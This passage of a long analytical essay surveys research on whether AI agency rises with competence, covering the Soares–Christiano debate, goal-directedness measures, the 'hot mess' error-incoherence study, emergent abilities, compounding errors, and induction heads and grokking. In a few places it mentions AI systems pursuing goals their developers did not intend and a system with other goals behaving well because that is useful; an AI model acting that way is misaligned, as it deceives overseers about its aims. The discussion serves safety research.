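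Soares adds, with less support, that the target a system pursues need not be the one its developers intended, which is also the worry behind the sharp left turn. A later reviewer of Soares's post called the link between competence and pursuing long-term goals a "duality". An investor who complains that AI can't build a company by itself and a safety researcher who is relieved that AI isn't pursuing long-term goals are describing the same behaviour, so progress on the investor's problem removes the researcher's reason for relief. The reviewer also saw ways a more competent system could remain safe. For example, it might want both to finish a long job and to act with integrity, and the second desire might win when they conflict.

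### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things, but thought Soares overstated the connection between wanting and long tasks. A 2023 language model asked how to achieve X could already suggest ways around obstacles, and with the right tools it could often achieve X. That counts as wanting X by Soares's definition, but the model would pursue Y if the user asked for Y instead. Arguments about dangerous AI depend on a system having goals that people can't control or test for, and Christiano complained that Soares's post shifted from the harmless meaning of "want" to this dangerous one.

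Christiano also expects wanting to increase gradually, but he attributes it to training. He thinks a system that earns high reward in many different situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that regularly accompanies it. He expects this tendency to grow as models become more competent, whether or not their tasks get longer, and thinks each new model provides evidence about it.

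Other commenters argued that a system could do long tasks without any long-term goal. Suppose a person rates each hour of an AI's work on a six-month project by how useful it looks. The AI may learn to care only about the current hour's rating, while the project moves forward because the rater cares about the final result. Companies often work like this. Someone replied that companies still depend on employees wanting something, namely to please their bosses, but that doesn't settle whether anyone below the top needs to want anything six months away. How dangerous a system is depends a great deal on how far ahead its goals extend.

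Another objection was that a chess program does nothing to stop a person from flipping the board over. It plans many moves ahead within the game but has no goals about the room where the game takes place. On this view, goal-directedness varies in breadth as well as strength, and Soares's argument applies best to tasks whose obstacles come from the open world.

One commenter who largely shared Soares's view replied to Christiano that wanting is a spectrum. The commenter said that a suitable prompt and scaffold move a language model some way along it, that future systems will be further along, and that whether people can see and control what a system wants is a separate question. Christiano said he would rather people read that AI agents already pursue goals, and that more competent ones would be increasingly scary if their goals conflicted with ours. The commenter was already arguing almost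 exactly that, so the two sides were close.

I think Christiano's distinction still holds after the exchange. The link between doing long tasks and wanting things is strong for goals that somebody gives the system, and much weaker for the system's own goals.

### A prediction about tool-like AIs

One commenter asked Soares for predictions that could prove the theory wrong, and offered some in return. The commenter gave a 70% chance that, by 1 December 2025, AIs could write novels that did at least as well in blind comparisons as a random novel from a typical American bookshop. If they could, the commenter gave an 85% chance that AIs "basically as tool-like as GPT-4", OpenAI's main model in 2023, could do it, for a combined chance of about 60%. The commenter expected most real-world agency to come from scaffolds that prompt for it, rather than from the language model itself.

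The deadline has passed, but the 85% prediction is hard to score. *AIs can beat human fiction writers* reports that AI can outdo professional writers at flash fiction, at least for undiscerning readers, mostly because the professionals' stories were very bad. Flash fiction doesn't test whether an author can hold a plot together for a whole book. The participants also never settled what "tool-like" meant. The commenter offered to work out a definition with others and suggested polling researchers on how much a system seemed to want things, but another participant thought a precise definition would require several new scientific insights.

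The evidence for the broader idea is mixed. The personal agents of 2026 still get their goals mostly from their users, which fits the commenter's view. But a dot also starts tasks before anyone asks, which GPT-4 in a chat window did not do. Developers have made AI better at long tasks partly by building systems that are less like tools, as Soares would expect, though a more tool-like system might have done the same work.

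### Measuring goal-directedness by degree

If goal-directedness is a spectrum, it should be measurable. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which builds on Dennett's test for attributing goals. It measures how much better the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a particular goal predicts the system's choices than random guessing does.

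The hypothesis has to allow for agents that pursue a goal badly, so the method considers every level of success an agent could have. For each level, it takes the behaviour that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible, which avoids building in extra assumptions. The score comes from whichever of these models predicts the system best:

MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( ln m(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

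Here s is what the system observes, d is what it chooses, n is the number of options, and m is one of the models. The sum runs over all the decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. For a single decision, each model has the form

m(d | s) = exp(β·U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β·U(d′, s))

where U is the expected value of a choice, the sum runs over all the options d′, and β is how reliably the agent picks better ones. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random.

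MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model has β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The mouse's score is then

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. The other values in this table follow from the same formula.

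| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

The mouse doesn't become an agent at any particular row. But MEG rises faster as the mouse becomes more reliable. Going from 50% to 60% reliability adds 0.02, while going from 90% to 100% adds about 0.32.

The score doesn't change if we measure the value of cheese in different units, and it is zero for any goal the system can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because "it is avoiding cheese" predicts its choices just as well. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, reaching 6.9 for ten two-way choices, because a longer task gives more chances to tell a goal from luck. This fits well with Soares's argument.

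MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on simulated agents that had to reach a corner of a small grid without being blown over a cliff. As they made more of an agent's moves random, its MEG fell towards zero. When they enlarged the target area, even the best possible agent scored lower for reaching it, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. When they used the method to search for other goals that might explain the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent was heading for the nearest squares of the target and that narrower goal predicted its path better.

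The method is difficult to apply to language models. The tester has to choose which outcomes to consider, and the score may be misleadingly low if they don't think of the model's real goal. A model that always gives the same output gets the maximum score for producing exactly that output, which is uninformative. The method also requires running many alternative behaviours in the same environment, which may take too much computation in realistic settings.

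### Do models use the abilities they have?

Another problem with MEG is that a weak system trying its best can look almost random. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from skill by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully. Shah is one of the co-authors. Their formula is

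GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give an average of 15 cm, its measuring skills would allow 17 cm, and it builds a tower of 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is 1.5/2, or 0.75, because it gained 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm. A less skilled model that builds a 16 cm tower, the most its skills allow, scores 1.

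To find out what a model could do, the researchers tested each skill separately. In the tower task, the model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. Averaging 16 readings cuts that error to 2.5%. They first asked the model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

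In one of the three other tasks, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while the software replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined everything. The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks.

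Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, even though no task involved more than five blocks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't, and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" made it slightly more goal-directed, but not fully.

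Everitt and colleagues also found no strong relation between how skilled a model was and how fully it used its skills (its goal-directedness). GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the tower. Goal-directedness still seems to be a fairly stable trait of a model, because the models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, and mostly in the same order when the researchers measured how persistently the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down.

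Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two of the newest models in the test, came closest to a full score. This may reflect a rise from one generation to the next, but eight models are too few to establish a trend. The researchers left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, because these often made up the environment's responses. All eight models are also old by December 2026 standards. Developers may have trained them to keep answers short, in which case a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing a different goal rather than making too little effort.

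### Coherent mistakes or a hot mess?

If agency rises with competence, one might expect the failures of more capable systems to look increasingly like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned this, pointing out that humans are very clever and still a "hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

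error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 100, and one model always answers 110 while another answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both are wrong by 10 every time, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

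Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance across attempts. The researchers call this their most robust finding.

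Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty might explain the pattern. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments leave the conclusion underdetermined. The researchers partly addressed difficulty by splitting the answers to a single question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, with similar accuracy. This rules out differences between questions as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show why some attempts run long. An attempt may run long because the model's reasoning has already gone wrong.

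The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy general knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed flat or fell as models grew, though the results were noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error).

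In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that variance's share of error is a poor measure of a system's coherence. Suppose a better model cuts bias² from 60 to 10 and variance from 40 to 20. The model is now more accurate and more consistent, but variance's share of the error has risen from 40% to 67%. By this measure, a superhuman system that almost never failed could count as highly incoherent, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also points out that the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability, which is different from having a wrong goal.

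One of the researchers replied that "coherence" was a confusing word, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout. It keeps the argument that systems which optimise a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems, so nobody should expect one without considerable effort. RobertM answers in a post that systems which write grammatical English are also a vanishingly small fraction. Training doesn't pick systems at random, and developers are making that effort.

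I think the objection to the word is right, but the finding about long tasks is still evidence against the view that a 2025 model that fails on a long task has usually been pursuing some other goal all along. It doesn't refute Soares, whose claim is about systems that succeed at long tasks. A model can hold steadily to a goal on tasks within its ability and become erratic on tasks slightly beyond it, while the range of tasks it can manage grows as it improves.

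A commenter on RobertM's post distinguished relative coherence from absolute coherence. Relative coherence is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could. Absolute coherence is how much the system can bring together for one purpose. Google probably has less relative coherence than when it had ten employees, but it can carry out far larger projects. Long tasks need absolute coherence, which can rise even while relative coherence stays low.

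Hägele and colleagues themselves make an exception for badly chosen training goals. They worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, more capable models will pursue it consistently, so that bias dominates. They couldn't test this because their tasks had clear right answers.

### How far have competence and agency risen together?

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* provides the most direct evidence that agency and competence rise together. The paper introduces simple tests of traits expected to underlie success at long tasks, such as persistence and adaptability, and compares the scores with results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Adaptability scores had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench results, which means that differences in one account for about 90% of the differences in the other. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8.

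These results are preliminary and may exaggerate the connection. Newer models tend to be better at most things, so scores on two tests can rise together even if neither skill depends on the other, just as children with bigger feet tend to know more words. The block-stacking results, which adjust for skill, showed a weak link. A developer can apparently make a model more capable without an equal increase in how readily it uses its abilities.

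The ability to keep working towards an assigned goal seems to have grown with competence, and on long tasks the two are hard to separate even in principle. Persistence in using that ability has tracked competence less closely. None of these experiments shows that models have become more inclined to pursue goals of their own, and better scores may not reveal whether they have. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success becomes a weaker sign of good goals as systems become more capable, because a system with other goals may find it useful to behave well. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about whether agency will arrive suddenly by tracking competence on long tasks, but only about agency in pursuing goals that people assign.

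## How can steady improvement look like a sudden jump?

The same improvement can look smooth on one scale and abrupt on another, which makes it hard to judge how fast competence on long tasks is rising. Researchers have argued about this since 2022, when several language models seemed to pick up new skills all at once. Those skills were abilities like arithmetic rather than agency, but the same mathematics applies to any task that requires an agent to get many steps right.

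### The jumps of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of skills that small models lacked and larger ones had. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, for example, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, even as training computation rose by several factors of ten. Then the version with 13 billion weights, which took about 2 × 10²² calculations to train, scored well above chance. Google's LaMDA made a similar jump, but only at 68 billion weights and about 10²³ calculations.

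Such jumps were hard to foresee. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason and that a different kind of model might do better. Google later got above-chance results with PaLM, a model of the same general kind, mainly by making it much larger.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring was part of the explanation, because a test that accepts only an exact answer can hide gradual progress. On six of the tasks, small models assigned steadily higher probability to the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to get a series of steps right.

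### Changing the score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of score produced most of the jumps. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. If it gets each token right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens, it gets the whole answer right with probability about p^L. The average number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For a five-token answer, as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from about 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls from about 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

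| Chance of getting each token right | Fully correct answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 40% | 1% | 3 |
| 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

The middle column seems to show a skill appearing somewhere around the fourth row. The last column shows steady progress throughout.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether a sudden jump can come from how answers are scored. It compared four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The larger models scored much higher when only exact answers counted, but the jump disappeared when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens. When the models were given many more problems, even the smallest was right more often than chance. Earlier tests had too few problems to detect such rare successes.

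Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in a different way. A model usually gets full marks if it gives the right option the highest probability, and nothing otherwise. Suppose there are four options and the model rates the three wrong ones equally. If its probability for the right option rises from 24% to 26%, its mark goes from zero to full. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers by how close its probabilities were to the truth, its jumps on these tests disappeared too. Two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump deliberately. Image-compressing networks that improved smoothly with size seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the researchers counted only images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff.

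### What the rescoring leaves open

In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." This goes well beyond the paper, which states that it doesn't rule out emergent abilities in language models.

One problem with partial credit is that the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. Wei replied that in arithmetic only the right answer counts, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). This applies even more to agents. If an agent books a flight with the right date, airport and price but the wrong passenger's name, the customer can't board. Partial credit can also be misleading. If the right answer is 378, then 379 and 978 each have one wrong digit, but only 379 is close.

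Another problem, which CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out, is that researchers devised the smooth scores after they had seen the jumps. To forecast a dangerous ability, they would need to know in advance which smooth score to track. That is easy for addition but hard for something like planning a biological attack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, adds that it is unclear whether anyone can predict the score people care about from the smooth one.

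Some jumps also remain when researchers use a different score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two broad exams, one in Chinese, began to rise only after the model's general error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. This held for accuracy and for two continuous scores. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), networks that differed only in their random seeds fell into separate clusters on an addition test, again under a continuous score. The choice of score seems to explain some of the reported jumps but not all, as a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes.

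### Long tasks and compounding errors

An agent's task is like a very long answer. Suppose it has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing is then

P = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

To find the length of task that the agent finishes half the time, set pⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n ln(p) = ln(0.5), so

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

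| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | 0.003% |
| 95% | about 14 | 0.6% |
| 99% | about 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | about 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | about 6,900 | 99% |

An agent that improves from 95% to 99.9% success per step gains less than five percentage points on a test of single steps, but on the 100-step task it goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that short tests can make progress seem to slow while the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially.

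Under this formula, success on any long task rises from 10% to 90% as the error rate per step falls by a factor of about 22. The rise starts at a lower error rate for a task of 10,000 steps than for one of 100, but it takes the same proportional reduction in errors. Early progress is easy to miss because an agent with ten times the error rate that gives 50% success finishes the task only about once in 1,000 attempts.

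### Do steps fail independently?

The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that one mistake doesn't make another more likely, and that no mistake can be undone. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tested similar assumptions against METR's results for AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Each agent then has a half-life, which is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one hour has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task, because doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

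Under this model, tasks that an agent can complete 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it can complete half the time. For 99% reliability, they are about one seventieth as long. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which is reasonably close to the predicted third. Humans didn't fit the model as well. They completed about half of the tasks that were an hour and a half long, so their predicted success rate at 12 hours was about 6%, but their actual rate was more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

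Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

P(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here t is the length of the task, s sets the scale, and κ describes how the risk changes as the task goes on. The risk is constant if κ is 1, as in Ord's model, and seems to fall if κ is below 1. Hamilton found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew the idea of a constant rate.

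The choice of curve makes a large difference away from the middle, as this table shows for three agents with the same 50% length.

| κ | Success at a tenth of the 50% length | Success at ten times the 50% length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant risk) | 93% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 84% | 6% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 74% | 20% |

With κ at 0.6, an agent occasionally completes very long tasks well before it can do them reliably. This would give more warning than constant risk would.

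But the risk may only seem to fall because the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. An agent will complete 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. On average, an agent that gets through the first hour has an 82% chance of getting through the second, up from 50%, even though the risk never changes within any task. This is because agents that get through the first hour are more likely to be working on easy tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

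Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a declining curve of this kind can't show that risk falls within a task, and so compares succeeding twice on one task with succeeding once on a longer one. If the risk is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once on an equally difficult two-hour task. For the leading models, Zhao found that succeeding twice was typically only as hard as succeeding once on a task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. This suggests that the risk rises during a task, or that the difficulty of a task grows faster than the time humans need for it.

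Zhao's finding rests on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. When Zhao separated tasks that people had timed from those with estimated times, the finding was no longer clear for any leading model in the newer of two sets of METR results. Still, an agent's attempts at the same task do seem to succeed or fail together. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. An agent often either has the abilities a task requires or lacks them, so its success rate on a single task may change more abruptly than its average over many tasks.

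### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues looked at individual steps more directly. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure was in carrying out simple instructions.

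Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group, had to answer without reasoning first, more than half its runs contained a mistake within 15 turns. At a constant success rate of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models went longer without a mistake than smaller ones, even though both were almost perfect on the first turn.

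To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers. When they made all the earlier answers correct, very large models were still almost perfect on turn 100. The more mistakes they inserted, the further accuracy on turn 100 dropped. Making the models larger didn't fix this. A plausible explanation is that models learn in pre-training to continue whatever pattern they see, including a pattern of wrong answers.

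Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions that models could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could do 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. By the compounding formula, that is about one error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude. Both would probably make no errors on a test of a hundred steps, but GPT-5 could do a task five times as long with the same accuracy. The experiment shows how a tiny difference in error rate per step can become a large difference in the length of task a model can complete, though these models are now old and adding numbers is much simpler than real work.

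### What changes when agents repair their mistakes?

On the strict measure that Sinha and colleagues used, a run fails at the first mistake. In most real work, an agent can go back and fix things. Let e be the error rate per step, and let r be the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs before they do lasting damage. Only the remaining errors are fatal, so

P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

and the length of task that the agent finishes half the time is approximately 0.69 / (e(1 − r)). With an error rate of 1%, an agent that repairs nothing can handle 69 steps. If it repairs 90% of its errors, it can handle 693, and if it repairs 99%, about 6,900. It makes just as many mistakes as before.

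Repair can also make growth faster than exponential. Suppose the error rate halves every year. If r stays the same, the length doubles every year, which is exponential growth. If r also rises by ten percentage points a year, the length more than doubles each year, and the factor it grows by increases from one year to the next.

| Year | Error rate | Share repaired | Steps completed half the time | Same, if the share repaired stays at 50% |
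|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 138 | 138 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 60% | 346 | 277 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 70% | 924 | 554 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 80% | 2,772 | 1,109 |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 90% | 11,090 | 2,218 |

The length grows 2.5-fold in the first year and fourfold in the last, because raising the repair rate from 50% to 60% removes only a fifth of the fatal errors, while raising it from 80% to 90% removes half. This acceleration can't continue forever. If the agent never repairs more than 90% of its errors, growth falls back to doubling every year, though from a much higher level.

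Repairs also take work, and this can create a real threshold. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into 80 operations. Suppose each error adds five steps of repair work, and those steps can go wrong too. The average total is then

n / (1 − 5e)

A 20-step task takes an average of about 27 steps if the error rate is 5%, 40 if it is 10%, and 80 if it is 15%. As the error rate approaches 20%, the average grows without limit, and above 20% the agent usually creates new work faster than it can finish it. The same mathematics describes the chain of ideas that becomes self-sustaining when each idea leads to at least one more, but here the agent finishes only if the chain of new work ends. An agent whose error rate fell from 21% to 19% would perform almost the same on single steps, but it would go from often never finishing the task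 to always finishing eventually.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that current agents seldom recover from their first mistake and rarely even notice it, though its sample was fairly small. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that between 39% and 44% of successful runs on 36 tasks included an error that the agent had noticed and fixed. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the second covers only successful runs, and agents that never noticed their errors would mostly be among the failures.

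Recovery also depends on whether anything alerts the agent to its mistake. In the simulated world of *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually recovered when the software rejected an action, though one tried invalid building sites 468 times before placing seven buildings. They did much worse when no error message appeared. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) considers office tasks in which a mistake can become visible more than 20 steps after the agent made it, when much of the later work may depend on it.

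Better models don't necessarily fix a larger share of their mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its mistakes, while the strongest model answered 94% correctly and fixed only 16.7%. Perhaps the stronger model's mistakes were harder to spot. After corrections, it still had only about 5% of questions wrong, compared with 25% for GPT-3.5.

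Checking can also do harm, because a model that reconsiders its work sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) therefore recommends counting both repaired errors and spoiled answers. An agent with a 1% error rate that repairs 90% of its errors can handle 693 steps, but only about 116 if it also ruins one correct step in 200.

### Which quantities jump?

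How long a jump lasts depends on how fast the underlying error rate falls. METR found in 2025 that the length of task that agents could complete half the time was doubling about every seven months, and Ord pointed out that a failure rate that halves every seven months would explain this. Success on any given long task would then take about two and a half years to rise from 10% to 90%. If Zhao's estimates for the leading models are right, and better models simply stretch the whole curve of success against task length, the same rise would take 12 to 16 months on an individual task. It could be shorter still if agents get better at repairing their mistakes. On these figures, a jump caused by compounding alone would probably take a year or more, so at least one annual safety review should fall during it.

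Both sides of the dispute can be right about different quantities. Shah's expectation of continuous progress fits the error rate per step, which can fall smoothly for years. People who expect a threshold may be right about the chance that an agent finishes a month-long project without help, which stays near zero for most of those years and then rises quickly. An employer who needs 90% reliability will see an even later and sharper change, since an agent that succeeds 60% of the time may be of little use to them.

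These calculations weaken the support for Ruthenis's view that general intelligence is all or nothing, because none of them requires a new mechanism, but they don't rule one out. If a developer knew an agent's error and repair rates and still couldn't predict its leap in performance on long tasks, compounding would not fully explain the leap. The calculations also don't show whose goal the agent is pursuing.

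## Do abrupt changes happen inside networks during training?

Some jumps in test scores come from new mechanisms inside a network, though compounding errors can also cause a jump without one. Researchers have watched a few of these mechanisms form in small networks. Their studies follow a single model through training by examining checkpoints, which are copies saved along the way, whereas most arguments about emergence compare finished models of different sizes.

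### Induction heads

The best-known case dates from 2022, when Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one. Suppose a story mentions "Inspector Varga" once, and "Inspector" comes up again 300 words later. Two heads in different layers can work together to predict the name:

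1. A head in an earlier layer attaches to each word a note of the word before it. "Varga" now carries the note "comes after Inspector".
2. When the model reaches the second "Inspector", a head in a later layer searches the text for a word with that note, and finds "Varga".
3. The same head copies "Varga" forward as the likely next word.

The head that searches and copies is an induction head. It works for names the model has never seen, so it helps with almost any text that repeats itself.

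Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that they examined 34 models, and that every one with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before the change, the advantage was below 0.15 nats, meaning that the model gave the right token at most 1.16 times as much probability late in a passage as it did early on. Afterwards the advantage was about 0.4 nats, or about 1.5 times as much probability, whatever the model's size. The score is continuous, so all-or-nothing marking can't explain the jump. When the researchers changed the network's design to make induction heads easier to form, the jump came earlier.

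A simple model shows why two parts that are useful only together can appear so quickly. Let a and b be the strengths of the two heads, and let the benefit be a × b. Training strengthens each head in proportion to how much a small increase in its strength would help, which equals the strength of the other head, so each grows faster as the other gets stronger. If both start at 1% of full strength, the benefit is 0.01%. Halfway through the process, both are at 10% and the benefit is only 1%. Three quarters of the way through, the benefit is 10%, and the remaining 90% arrives in the last quarter. In real networks the earlier head forms first, perhaps because it has other uses, but the same principle applies.

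Chai and Railton's seven capacities for agency could behave like this if each were of little use without the others. But induction heads are a weak precedent for a leap from one generation of AI to the next, because they form early in training and at a similar point in models of very different sizes. Five billion tokens is 0.05% of a 10-trillion-token training run.

### Grokking and the progress beneath it

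In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described a jump in performance that they called grokking. They trained small networks on tables of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. In one experiment, a network saw half of a division table and had to fill in the rest. It was nearly perfect on the half it had seen within 1,000 training steps, but it took close to a million steps to do as well on the other half. For most of that time, it seemed to have only memorised the answers it was shown.

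In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what was happening in a similar network, one that did addition on a "clock" with 113 hours. The finished network represented each number as an angle on a circle and added the angles with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network used several circles at once, with the numbers running round each at a different speed, because neighbouring answers look almost alike on a single circle. Once the researchers knew this, they could measure how much of the mechanism was already present at earlier checkpoints. They tested how well the network did with everything except the circles removed, and then with only the circles removed.

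They found three stages. The network first memorised the examples. Then the circles grew steadily, but answers to unseen problems stayed poor because the memorised answers still interfered. Finally, a training rule that penalises large weights removed the memorised answers, and the score on unseen problems rose sharply, although the mechanism was largely in place before then.

This result supports each camp on a different point. A new mechanism replaced an old one, as people who expect a threshold would predict, and tests of behaviour gave almost no warning. But the new mechanism grew by degrees, and someone who knew what to look for could have tracked it, which is roughly what Ruthenis hoped tools for inspecting networks would make possible. Nanda and colleagues knew what to look for only because they had reverse-engineered the finished network, and nobody has a comparable description of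 goal-directed control in a large model. Grokking also depends on showing a network the same few thousand examples repeatedly, whereas language models see most of their pre-training text only a few times.

### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model to explain why networks' overall error in predicting text falls so smoothly as they grow, even if they learn some skills abruptly. They assumed that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that training adds the most frequently needed skills first.

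Rank the skills by how often they come up, and suppose that skill number k comes up in proportion to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive number. A model that has learned the first n skills makes errors only when it needs one of the others. Its remaining error is therefore proportional to

Σ k^−(α+1), summed over all k greater than n

For large n, an integral gives a close approximation to this sum:

∫ k^−(α+1) dk from n to infinity = n^−α / α

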